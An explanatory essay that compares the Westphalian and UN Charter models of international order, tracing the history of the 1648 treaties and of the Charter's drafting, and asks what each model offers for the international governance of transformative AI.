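# The Westphalian and UN Charter models of international order and the governance of transformative AI

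## What the two models say and what governing AI may require

The Westphalian and UN Charter models are two accounts of international order, or how independent countries deal with one another when no government stands above them. The Westphalian model is named after the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, although the idea took shape much later. In this model, each state is supreme within its own territory and free from outside interference. The UN Charter model comes from the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations. It keeps states sovereign but forbids them to attack one another, and it gives a small body, the Security Council, the power to make decisions that bind them all.

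Both models appear in arguments about artificial intelligence. A government that wants its own chips, data centres and AI models so that it doesn't depend on anyone else is thinking in Westphalian terms, while one that wants a UN agency to set limits for everyone is thinking in terms of the Charter. AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and whether either model suits such a technology depends on what the model provides for and what governing the technology would require.

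### The two models

The American political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, describes the Westphalian model as having four elements. Territory means that a government rules an area rather than, as in a tribal order, a group of people. Autonomy means that no outsider has authority in that area. Mutual recognition means that states accept one another as fit to make treaties, and control means that they expect one another to manage what happens within and across their borders. Each government therefore makes the law in its own territory, and international rules bind only the states that have agreed to them. States enforce those rules through self-help. A state with a grievance can protest, retaliate, look for allies or fight, but a weak one may have no good option.

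Krasner argues that the world has never fully followed this model. In his view, every major peace treaty since 1648 breached it in some way, and sovereignty never had a golden age from which to decline. He calls the result "organized hypocrisy" because rulers know and profess the rules but break them when doing so benefits them. Anyone who says that AI is eroding sovereignty therefore needs to specify which earlier period they are comparing with the present.

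The Charter model keeps much of this. States remain legal equals whatever their power (sovereign equality), and they must not coerce one another over matters that each may decide for itself (non-intervention). The big change is that a state may fight in self-defence but may not attack. If the fifteen-member Security Council finds that a situation threatens the peace, it may also order sanctions or military action under Chapter VII of the Charter. These orders bind every UN member, including those with no vote on them. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision. The Council has no standing army, so it relies on states to carry out its orders. Outside peace and security, rules still come mostly from treaties that states may join or refuse.

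Neither model amounts to world government, a single authority able to make and enforce law over all states. In both, the full members are states, which makes governing AI awkward because companies build the leading systems. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert panel the UN Secretary-General set up, notes that these companies often have more direct influence over how people use AI than most countries do acting alone.

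### Four meanings of sovereignty

People who argue about AI and sovereignty often mean different things by "sovereignty". Krasner distinguished four senses of the word in a 1999 book, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies all four to AI.

*Domestic sovereignty* is a government's authority inside its own country and its ability to exercise that authority effectively. China exercises it through rules on labelling AI-generated content. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a largely Chinese group, presents these rules as a response to risks such as deepfakes.

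*Interdependence sovereignty* is the ability to control the movement of goods, people, money and data across borders. US rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, yet Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The smuggling casts doubt on the United States' power to enforce its rules, though it still has the right to make them.

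A state has *international legal sovereignty* when other states recognise it as an equal that can sign treaties and join organisations. Yew and colleagues give the example of the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore and Rwanda developed under a forum of 108 small countries and presented at the UN in September 2024. None of these countries is likely to build a leading model alone, but each has standing to negotiate, and they can negotiate as a group.

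*Westphalian sovereignty* is narrower than the Westphalian model. It means the exclusion of outside authority from a country's own political structures. Krasner later renamed it "Vattelian", after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, because it owed so little to 1648. Yew and colleagues give an example from South Korea, where OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islets as the subject of a dispute with Japan. That contradicted the government's position and spurred efforts to build Korean models. The example stretches the term slightly, because a foreign chatbot has influence over South Koreans but no authority over them. Foreign inspectors with a legal right to enter a Korean data centre would fit Krasner's definition better.

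Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, a review of Krasner's book, praises the distinction between authority and control. Philpott argues, however, that interdependence sovereignty, one of the four senses, is purely a matter of control and therefore not sovereignty at all. The typology still explains how two people can disagree about whether a country would lose sovereignty under an AI treaty and both be partly right. A state that signs such a treaty uses its international legal sovereignty. If the treaty lets inspectors in, the state gives up some Westphalian sovereignty, much as the members of the European Union did when they created a common court. It may gain interdependence sovereignty in return, if the parties together can track chips that none of them could track alone.

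Krasner also identifies four ways in which states come to give up autonomy. Under a "convention", such as a human rights accord, a state accepts outside scrutiny whatever the others do. Under a "contract", it keeps its side only as long as the others keep theirs. The other two ways are coercion and outright imposition by the strong. An agreement between rivals to limit AI would presumably be a contract, so it would be worth little unless each side could find out what the other was doing.

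### Transformative AI

The standard definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky adds a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

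- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and for roughly what people cost, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- It could itself be the main driver, for instance as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

Transformative AI need not be conscious or have the full range of human abilities. A system that excelled at a few sciences and was useless at everything else could qualify. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more.

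Readers tend to underestimate how large a change the definition requires. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did, and more than what people call the second and third industrial revolutions. People who describe AI as a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean a much smaller change. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise distinguishes levels of transformation, and places mass surveillance and AI's current effects on business far below Karnofsky's threshold.

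By late 2026 AI was doing a great deal of skilled work without clearly meeting the second of Karnofsky's tests. In November the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*). The tasks came from one small organisation, so the result is limited evidence. The definition is also hard to use in regulation because it describes an effect on the world, which nobody can observe until it is under way. Rules written in advance have to apply to something that already exists, which in practice is usually frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

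### Why AI is an international matter

The case for international rules starts with the limited reach of national regulators. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI observes that AI's raw materials, from minerals to training data, come from all over the world and its products go everywhere, while a regulator's powers stop at the border. The World Internet Conference group reaches the same conclusion. Competition adds to the problem because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to regulate its own companies lightly.

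The leading developers are based in very few places. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, both in San Francisco. China has strong developers, many of which publish their models' weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) for anyone to download, but it has less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Few states could match that, and many have had no part in writing the rules. The UN panel examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN in 2024 and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

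AI capability is growing very fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, measures it by "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so it is more certain than the horizons themselves, which could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way.

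The cost of a given level of ability is falling too, but the rate depends on the measure. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell 13-fold a year on average. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted posted prices for quality across the whole market and found something closer to a halving each year. It also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because "reasoning" models use more computation on each task. Zhu's figures are probably more useful to a business planning its budget, but the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score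 seems a better guide for a government worried about who will soon be able to afford a dangerous ability.

Frontier AI is getting more expensive, which keeps it in the hands of a few companies that a regulator could in principle monitor. But capabilities that were at the frontier a year or two ago are getting cheaper, so they are spreading to people regulators don't know about.

### Six tasks

Several groups have listed the functions that international AI governance might need. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by a team from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, lists eight. The UN panel lists seven, ranked from "soft" (scientific consensus) to "hard" (compliance). Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) lists four, drawn from existing bodies such as those for civil aviation and nuclear energy. Together, the lists suggest six tasks.

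| Task | Ho and colleagues | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what developers are building | Consensus on opportunities and risks | Horizon-scanning, scientific consensus | Technical understanding of risks |
| Agreeing limits | Safety norms and standards | Norm elaboration, mediation of standards | Common standards and codes of conduct |
| Verifying compliance | Monitoring of compliance | Reporting, peer review, verification | Monitoring of global risks, but not of compliance as such |
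| Enforcing | Control of inputs (the nearest item) | Accountability, enforcement | None |
| Sharing benefits | Access to advanced AI | Cooperation on data, computing and talent | Access to resources |
| Acting fast enough | None | Stabilization, response | Response to global risks |

Ho and colleagues also list safety research and the joint development of frontier AI, which have no rows of their own because they serve several of these tasks.

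*Seeing what developers are building* is hard because much of the evidence is a trade secret. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster. An international observer would meet the same objection from companies and their governments.

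*Agreeing limits* means settling what developers may not build or do, and who decides. The limits could apply to models, the computing power that goes into them, or particular uses. Ho and colleagues expect it to be hard to keep any standard matched to risks that change so quickly.

*Verifying compliance* covers audits, inspections, and technical means of checking that a party is keeping its commitments. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that a verification scheme must specify exactly what it attests and what would trigger a closer look. Ho and colleagues think adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, though they acknowledge that rival powers may share an interest in safe systems.

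*Enforcing* means responding when somebody breaks the rules, and the lists offer the least here. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes steps that begin with compulsory repairs and closer monitoring. Control of inputs such as chips could deny a violator the means to continue. The feedback in the UN panel's 2024 consultations was that enforcement and the other hard functions would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for them.

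*Sharing benefits* responds to a complaint about fairness, since the countries with the most to gain from AI may lack the power supply, computers or trained people to use it. Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that offering access to advanced systems could also persuade states to accept a system of rules. But a general-purpose model shared for medicine or farming can also be used for other purposes.

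*Acting fast enough* applies to all the other five. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that any AI institution would have to allow for diplomacy moving more slowly than the technology, and the UN panel expected its own survey of AI governance to be out of date within months. At METR's rate, the time horizon would double nearly seven times during two years of treaty talks, so by the end models would be handling tasks about a hundred times longer than at the start.

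## 1648 to 1914: the Peace of Westphalia and the later idea of sovereign states

The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 inside the Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred territories across much of central Europe, headed by an emperor. Its members, the imperial estates, included princes, bishops and free cities. The estates had argued for a century about religion and about how much power the emperor should have. Denmark, then Sweden, then France joined the fighting, which turned a civil war into a European one. Talks opened in 1643, and on 24 October 1648 the emperor's envoys concluded the Treaty of Osnabrück with Sweden and the Treaty of Münster with France.

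The October treaties together make up the Peace of Westphalia, but they did not settle the affairs of Europe as a whole. France and Spain went on fighting each other, and Spain had made a separate peace with the Dutch in January 1648, according to the research centre of LWL, the regional authority for Westphalia. Most of the treaties' content concerns how the Empire would govern itself. *The non-Westphalian peace* (2014), an Oxford University Press blog post about the publisher's collection of historical treaties, points out that the clauses in which later scholars found state sovereignty or religious equality all belong to this internal settlement.

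### The terms of the peace

Article VIII of the Osnabrück treaty comes closest to the later model of sovereign states. It confirms the estates in their "ancient rights", including "the free exercise of their territorial rights, both spiritual and temporal", in the translation published by GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents. However, the estates already had these rights, and the article left them subject to the Empire's laws and courts. The Latin term, *ius territoriale*, meant something nearer to jurisdiction. *The Westphalian model and sovereign equality* (Stirk, 2012) reports that a French proposal to add a reference to "rights of sovereignty" failed. English versions of the Münster treaty do use the word "sovereignty" for what the emperor ceded to France in Metz, Toul and Verdun, but this describes a transfer of land rather than a rule for states in general.

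Under the same article, the Empire could not make laws, raise taxes, go to war or form alliances unless the estates voted to consent. A prince's power therefore came partly from sharing in the Empire's government, an arrangement that does not fit the Westphalian model.

Each estate could also make alliances with other estates or with foreigners "for its own preservation and security". The same clause forbade alliances against the emperor, the Empire, the public peace or the treaty itself, and kept in force each estate's oath to the emperor. Scholars have often treated this limited right as the mark of a sovereign state. The right also predated the treaty. Shine (2016), in *Treaties and Turning Points*, gives the example of Brandenburg, which allied with the Netherlands in 1605.

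The Osnabrück treaty limited rulers' power over the religion of their own subjects. Whichever side had held a church property on 1 January 1624 would keep it. Subjects who had practised their faith at any time in 1624 could continue to do so. Those who had not, and whose religion differed from their ruler's, could still worship at home, attend services nearby and send their children to schools of their own faith abroad. Rulers could not shut them out of trades, inheritances, hospitals or churchyards. The treaty extended these protections from Catholics and Lutherans to Calvinists, and ruled out every other religion.

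Straumann (2007), in *The Peace of Westphalia (1648) as a Secular Constitution*, accordingly reads the treaties as a constitution that imposed religious liberties on the estates. According to GHDI's introduction, rulers lost the right to make subjects choose between conforming and emigrating. But Article V still provides for a subject whose lord orders him to leave, who keeps the right to sell his property or have relatives manage it. The emperor, the most powerful ruler in the Empire, did not accept this restriction on rulers for his own hereditary lands.

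Catholics and Protestants also needed protection from each other in the imperial diet, the Empire's assembly. When the estates divided into two religious parties, whether over religion or any other question, Article V required them to settle the matter by "amicable agreement alone" rather than by majority vote. In effect, each party could block the other. The negotiators could not agree on whether a majority could impose taxes, and left that question to the next diet.

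The last important provision was the guarantee. Its fullest wording is in the Münster treaty, which is available in an old English translation under the title *Treaty of Westphalia*. All the parties promised to defend every article against anyone, whatever their religion. A party that suffered a breach first had to urge the offender to avoid hostilities and accept either a friendly settlement or the judgment of a court. If three years of this produced no result, and the injured party told the others so, all of them had to help it "with Counsel and Force to repel the Injury". No estate could take up arms to pursue a claim on its own. (GHDI's version of the matching Osnabrück clause requires the injured party to show that peaceful means "will be successful", which is evidently a slip for the opposite.)

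As parties to the peace, France and Sweden now had a legal duty to uphold the Empire's internal constitution. The German legal historian Heinhard Steiger, in *Concrete Peace and General Order*, adds that the emperor and the diet could no longer change that constitution without an act of international law. So even the Empire as a whole was not fully sovereign over its own affairs.

Steiger regards the guarantee as a new legal instrument. Earlier treaties had relied on oaths, which the pope could enforce or annul. But he does not consider it collective security, the later idea behind the UN Charter that all states should act together against an aggressor. The guarantee protected only the terms of these treaties and did not cover new disputes. France was at war with the emperor again in 1672. Inside the Empire, by Steiger's account, the procedures for settling disputes kept the peace for almost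 a century.

The treaties also bound people who had not agreed to them, whereas the Westphalian model rests on consent. Under the closing article of the Münster treaty, estates that refused to sign had to observe it as if they had signed.

### How the model came about

Stirk finds that the negotiators wanted to restore the pre-war order and took it for granted that rulers had ranks. They did not believe they were founding a system of equals. The Dutch envoys refused to meet the French unless they received the same honours as the Venetians. When the French asked whether the Dutch were claiming equality with the king of France, the envoys said no. They wanted a place just below the emperor and the kings, and above the German princes.

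The classic argument for the equality of states came a century later, in *The Law of Nations* (1758) by the Swiss jurist Vattel. In Stirk's account, Vattel starts from the premise that people are equal by nature, whatever their strength. Nations consist of people and live together with no ruler above them, as people would in a state of nature, so nations are equal too. "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant", Vattel wrote, and a small republic is as sovereign as a great kingdom. He knew that practice was different, having seen how France treated Switzerland. But his argument rested on natural law, meaning principles that reason can discover whatever rulers do. Vattel did not base it on the Peace of Westphalia, and appealing to a treaty would have weakened it.

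His contemporaries did not think the Empire had dissolved into sovereign states either. In 1773 the German jurist Johann Jakob Moser wrote that if a German ruler let others call him "sovereign", the imperial court could strike the title down. British writers of the period were more likely to date the European order from the Peace of Utrecht in 1713.

Historians created the first part of the model. In *Beyond the Nation-State* (2021), Vergerio draws on recent research to describe how conservative scholars, many of them at Göttingen, reacted to Napoleon's conquests by portraying Europe before 1789 as an orderly system of states that respected one another. The peace of 1648 gave them a convenient starting point for this system.

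Lawyers took longer to link the equality of states to Westphalia. Stirk gives two reasons for the delay. First, the great powers ran European affairs after the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15, which made equality hard to present as an established fact. Second, lawyers had derived equality from nature, and they needed a historical origin for it only when they turned increasingly to history as a source of law late in the nineteenth century. The English lawyer T. J. Lawrence linked equality to Westphalia in 1885, and French and American writers soon followed. The German-born jurist Lassa Oppenheim did the same in his 1905 textbook. Stirk notes that such claims were typically a sentence or two long and did not quote the treaties.

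The meaning of equality between states remained in dispute. In 1806 the Prussian writer Friedrich Gentz argued that states are equal only in that the law protects whatever rights each one has, and that those rights may differ. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, a plan for a new international court let every state appoint a judge, but only the great powers' judges would sit permanently. The Brazilian delegate Rui Barbosa objected that a right is not equal unless everyone can exercise it on the same terms. Extra votes or permanent seats for the strongest states would be compatible with Gentz's version of equality but not with Barbosa's.

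*The Peace of Westphalia, 1648–1948* (Gross 1948), written by the Austrian-born legal scholar Leo Gross for the treaty's 300th anniversary, became the standard reference for the model. It opened by comparing the new UN Charter with the peace as the "first great European or world charter". Gross called 1648 "the majestic portal which leads from the old into the new world", and described the new world as made up of many states, each sovereign at home and equal to the rest. Stirk finds nothing important in this account that earlier writers had not already said, especially the Italian Andrea Rapisardi Mirabelli in 1929. According to Vergerio, Gross noticed that the text of the treaties did not seem to contain these ideas, but assumed that they must have been the underlying principles. Many who cited him did not mention this difficulty.

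### The dispute over the "Westphalian myth"

The German scholar Andreas Osiander made the best-known attack on this history in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001). He argued that scholars of international relations judge the present against "a past that is largely imaginary", including when they ask whether the Westphalian system is ending. He attributed this imagined past to a nineteenth- and twentieth-century fixation on sovereignty.

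Much of Osiander's evidence concerns the Empire. The estates held rights of jurisdiction under a common law, and the power to make alliances was among the rights the treaties reaffirmed. By 1648 there was general agreement on returning to the pre-war position. The Empire then lasted until 1806, and for most of that time its members were neither sovereign nor simply subjects of the emperor. The standard theory has no category for this status. Shine adds that the members continued to send representatives to the diet, which kept control of legislation, war and taxation.

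Osiander also disputes the usual story of the war, in which states defended their independence against a bid by the emperor's family, the Habsburgs, to dominate Europe. He argues that it began as French and Swedish wartime propaganda and that nineteenth-century historians revived it because it suited them.

Those who still see 1648 as a turning point generally claim less for it than Gross did. Steiger, writing a few years before Osiander, agrees that the treaties were not a constitution for Europe. He calls them epochal because powers of many kinds made peace as legal equals, with no pope or emperor above them. They also gave their agreement priority over older law, including Church law. Later peace treaties between the same parties, at Nijmegen, Rijswijk and Utrecht, used the 1648 terms as their basis. *Europe in the Balance* (1998) ranks Westphalia with Vienna, Versailles and San Francisco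 among the few occasions when European nations acted together to reorder their affairs. Oxford University Press calls the conventional account a myth but still accepts 1648 as a fair symbol of a longer transition between political orders. Stirk lists a 2009 article by Sasson Sofer as an explicit rebuttal of the critics.

Steiger and Stirk disagree about equality, though both rely partly on the same quarrels over protocol. Steiger points out that all the monarchs ended up with the title "Majesty" and that the envoys of republics gained the same standing as those of kings. Stirk sees each state trying to rise in a hierarchy whose existence nobody questioned. The Dutch reply to the French supports Stirk on what the participants believed, but Steiger may be right that their concessions made it easier for later generations to think of states as equals.

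*The International History of (International) Sovereignty* reports that historians have "all but dispensed" with 1648 as the origin of the modern territorial state, which supports the critics on the main question. However, the critics can go too far. Vergerio writes that the treaties overturned the 1555 rule that a ruler decides the religion of his land, but Article V reaffirmed the 1555 settlement, and Steiger finds that rulers kept their power over religion within the limits set by the 1624 baseline.

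### Peoples outside the system

Nineteenth-century lawyers applied sovereign equality only to states they considered civilised, which in practice meant those of Europe and the Americas and a handful of others. They classed the rest of the world as colonies, protectorates and land belonging to nobody. Even states that qualified were not always invited to international conferences, and most of Latin America was absent from the first Hague conference in 1899.

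The consequences lasted well into the twentieth century. Vergerio explains that colonised peoples had almost no rights in international law against the states that ruled them, because they were not states themselves. If they took up arms, the law treated them as criminals rather than combatants, however just their cause or well organised their movement. The sovereign state became the normal form of government worldwide only with decolonisation, between the 1950s and the 1970s. Even then, some African and Caribbean leaders considered federations instead, and French and African politicians discussed a shared citizenship across several nations. Independence as separate states was a victory over empire, but it left out indigenous peoples and minorities who did not get their own state.

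Most of today's states gained sovereign equality within the past few generations. That may affect how their governments receive proposals for AI, although this is an inference and not a finding of these historians. A plan that lets a few advanced states set rules for everyone else could remind them of the old division between civilised states and the rest, even if the plan selects those few only because they have the chips.

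### What the correction changes for AI

People who write about technology companies often rely on the conventional history. Vergerio disputes a popular story in which the order born in 1648 is breaking down as power passes from states to other bodies, among them Facebook, Google and Amazon, until the world comes to resemble medieval Europe. She argues that private power on this scale is not new. The English and Dutch East India Companies, founded in 1600 and 1602, could lawfully rule subjects, mint money and wage war, and today's technology companies have far weaker formal powers. She concludes that the rise of technology companies does not show an unprecedented weakening of the state, and that giving states more power isn't the only possible remedy.

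The comparison works for legal powers but is less reassuring about AI, where much of the worry is about what a company's systems can do, whether or not the law gives the company any authority. Vergerio was also writing in 2021, before AI companies were nearly as important as they are now.

Other writers use "Westphalian" as a technical term. Yew and colleagues, for instance, use "Westphalian sovereignty" in Krasner's sense, to mean the exclusion of outside authority, a definition that doesn't depend on the treaties. Governments that want sovereign AI, or control over the AI they depend on, may therefore have good reasons that don't rest on seventeenth-century history. But the historical correction does remove one argument they might use, that foreign inspection of data centres would overturn a principle nearly four centuries old.

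The actual settlement of 1648 could even serve as a precedent for a "Westphalian" order in which states have obligations to one another. Its rulers kept most of their autonomy but accepted limits on how they treated their own subjects, and they gave outsiders a duty to intervene if anyone broke the terms. No historian discussed here proposes the settlement as a model for AI, so the comparison that follows is an inference from the treaty text.

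An AI agreement along these lines would leave each country to run its own AI industry. All countries would accept limits tied to a fixed baseline, as the religious terms were tied to 1624, and would have to help any country that suffered from a breach. At least on paper, that would cover two of the six tasks of AI governance, agreeing limits and enforcing them, but it would do little for the other four. The Westphalian guarantee had no inspectors and depended on an injured party noticing the breach and complaining. That was reasonable when the breach was a seized monastery or a ban on worship, which the victims could hardly miss. A breach of an AI agreement would be harder to notice, because nobody outside a data centre can easily tell what model its owners are training.

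The three-year wait would probably also be too long, given the pace of AI progress that METR measured. The guarantee worked largely by restoring what somebody had lost, such as a church, but there may be much less to restore after an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or a hospital system.

Unlike today's AI powers, the estates also shared courts, a diet and a body of law, so a member with a grievance had somewhere to take it before anyone used force. The United States and China have no common court that could rule on a disputed training run. France and Sweden are a better comparison because they were outsiders that had just been fighting the emperor, and they still accepted binding obligations towards him.

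The treaties required very little on armaments, where the parallel with limits on AI is closest. The armies had to disband, but each party could keep as many soldiers "as he judges necessary for his security". An AI treaty that let each government decide how much computing power it needed would probably limit nobody.

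## 1919 to 1945: how the UN Charter was made and how it works

After the First World War, governments tried to replace the self-help of the Westphalian model with collective security, or joint action against any aggressor. US President Woodrow Wilson persuaded the other victors to accept the idea in 1919, and the League of Nations was founded the next year. By 1940 it had plainly failed. The people who wrote the UN Charter had seen it fail and designed the UN with the League's faults in mind.

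### Why the League failed

The League started without the United States because the US Senate voted three times to reject the Treaty of Versailles, which would have made the country a member. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Creation of the United Nations*, the League also suffered from its unanimity rule, weak tools for punishing aggressors, and its members' reluctance to sacrifice their own interests for collective security. In the 1930s it failed to stop Japan in Manchuria, Italy in Ethiopia or Germany in central Europe.

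The League's unanimity rule required every member of its Council, permanent or not, to agree to any decision of substance. In most disputes this included the parties themselves, so a government accused of aggression could block an investigation of its own conduct. These details come from a 1945 statement by the great powers, which *Origin and Evolution*, an official UN history of the Charter's drafting, reprints in full.

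President Franklin Roosevelt had been calling for an end to this rule since 1923. Gladwyn Jebb, who led the planning at the British Foreign Office, thought the League would not work for a more basic reason: the great powers disagreed on essential things, and no rules or institutions could make up for that. Jebb and two colleagues, Alexander Cadogan and Charles Webster, still wanted stronger institutions. Their aims included a ban on the use of force unless the new Security Council authorised it (Burley and Davies 2020, *British nationals in the League and the UN*).

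### From Pasvolsky's draft to San Francisco

Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, began planning a new organisation in 1939. The work started in earnest in 1942, when a subcommittee met 45 times in nine months, and Roosevelt had a draft by March 1943. By the end of that year, the draft contained the basic parts of the Charter: an assembly of all nations, a court, a secretariat, and a small council for security matters in which the "Big Four" (the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China) each had a veto. This account comes from van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, published by the research group Forethought in January 2026. *Research note on the UN Charter* examines what the case might teach about governing advanced AI. It is based on 20 hours of work, mostly with two books, and describes its conclusions as tentative.

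In October 1943 the Big Four publicly promised an organisation founded on "the sovereign equality of all peace-loving states". Their officials met at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, from August to October 1944 and issued proposals for it. Pasvolsky's group did most of the work on these, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *United Nations*. The proposals described the Security Council's powers in detail but left its voting rules blank, with a note that the question was "still under consideration".

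Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the missing formula for voting in the Security Council at Yalta in February 1945. Any seven of the Council's eleven members could decide procedural matters. All other decisions needed seven votes, including those of every permanent member, though a party to a dispute had to abstain while the Council was trying to settle it peacefully. The Americans had proposed this formula, though people often remember the veto as a Soviet demand and Stalin did insist on one. The US State Department's *List of papers* shows American officials discussing, days after the conference, whether to reveal that the proposal was theirs.

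Delegations from fifty countries met in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June 1945. The veto was probably the most disputed subject, and on 22 May the other delegations sent the sponsoring powers 23 written questions about it. The sponsors replied that even a decision to investigate could start a "chain of events" ending in military action, so the veto had to apply from that decision onwards. It would also apply to any disagreement over whether a matter was procedural. The sponsors conceded that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute.

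They also pointed out that the veto was not a new privilege, since the League's permanent members had always had one. But every other member of the League's Council had one too, and the new formula took it away from all but five. The conference rejected Australia's proposal to exempt peaceful settlement from the veto and adopted the Yalta formula unchanged, though it never formally accepted the sponsors' interpretation.

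### What could have gone differently

Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some kind of veto was close to inevitable. The US Congress had made clear that it required a veto, and if the United States had one, the Soviet Union would have to have one too. The planners also expected the Council to command serious military forces, which made each great power more anxious to keep control of them. The sponsors could also block any amendment they disliked. Under Article 110, the Charter could not take effect until all five future permanent members had ratified it.

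France's permanent seat is the clearest example of an outcome that might have been different. Churchill was largely responsible for it, apparently because he wanted another European power to balance American influence. France itself needed persuading. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals promised it a permanent seat only "in due course", and the French government declined to sponsor the conference that later deleted those words at Canada's suggestion. Yet France's position is now among the most secure in international politics, because nobody can amend the Charter without French ratification. The founders of an AI organisation might likewise give a permanent veto to whichever countries led the field that year, and the members would then be stuck with that choice after other countries had taken the lead.

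The note also suggests, more tentatively, that the veto might not have come to be used so broadly. It points to the habits members formed in the UN's first years about what counted as a matter of substance, but adds that the Cold War may have made those habits likely. The sponsors' statement weakens this argument, because it set out most of the broad reading before anyone signed the Charter, and the smaller states signed anyway.

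### Lessons for an AI agreement

The note's account of the drafting suggests that a few governments settle the important terms before a conference opens. Van der Merwe and Hadshar find that the United States and the United Kingdom did most of the work on the Charter, and that the UK let the Americans take the credit to keep the support of American voters. The British foreign ministry (FCDO 2020) also gives British officials a key role, though it may favour its own staff. Ehrhardt, whose research the note relies on for the British side, complains in *Delivering on Ideas* that histories credit Roosevelt's team at the expense of other powers, including small ones, so more than two governments may have played an important part.

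Contemporaries disagreed about how much the San Francisco conference changed the Dumbarton Oaks draft. In 1945 Time's *From Where to Where* estimated that only 25% of the Charter came from Dumbarton Oaks. John Foster Dulles, an American lawyer who advised the US delegation, wrote in a passage Time published that the delegates had "substantially rewritten" the draft. But the 25% included the Security Council, and the magazine conceded that no change had materially weakened the great powers' control of it. Most additions concerned purposes, human rights, colonies, and economic and social work. Smaller states at an AI conference might similarly win a good deal on benefits and principles but little on who can block a decision.

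The influence of the other great powers is also hard to judge from who drafted the Charter. The Soviet Union contributed little text, but it could have refused to join, and the voting rules could not be settled until Stalin agreed. An American draft of an AI treaty would similarly need China's consent.

US domestic politics constrained the making of the Charter. Wilson had neglected the Senate and lost its vote on League membership, so Roosevelt's State Department showed members of Congress a draft in early 1943, and both houses passed resolutions supporting an international organisation that autumn. Roosevelt also made Arthur Vandenberg, an influential Republican senator, a delegate to San Francisco, as the US Capitol Visitor Center explains. Vandenberg and Dulles then worked on the provisions affecting Latin America, where they believed the Senate would insist on keeping American influence,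 according to Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter*. The State Department ran its first big publicity campaign, and the share of Americans who had heard of Dumbarton Oaks rose from 43% in December 1944 to 60% in March 1945. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

This is the best supported of the lessons, because the League and the UN are two cases with opposite results. But the cases also differed in other ways. For example, Pearl Harbor had done much to discredit isolationism before the publicity campaign began.

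The third lesson concerns campaigners. The State Department chose which groups could attend the San Francisco conference, and left out both isolationists and supporters of world government. According to the note, the groups that attended won three modest changes to the Charter: the addition of the word "education", a commitment to human rights with a commission to promote them, and Article 71, which lets the UN consult non-governmental organisations. They won no changes on security or the veto.

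Even these successes were only partly theirs. China had proposed adding education at Dumbarton Oaks, and the other sponsors had agreed to it by the time the conference began. The Dumbarton Oaks text already mentioned human rights, although only in its economic and social chapter. Dulles thought the conference had adopted the recommendations of American church groups "to a very large extent", but he was a spokesman for those groups and had a reason to overstate their influence. The note reports a larger success earlier, when a private commission under the historian James Shotwell produced a report that the State Department used as a basis for its Dumbarton Oaks proposal. Campaigners who want to influence an AI treaty might therefore do better to approach the officials drafting it than to wait for the conference.

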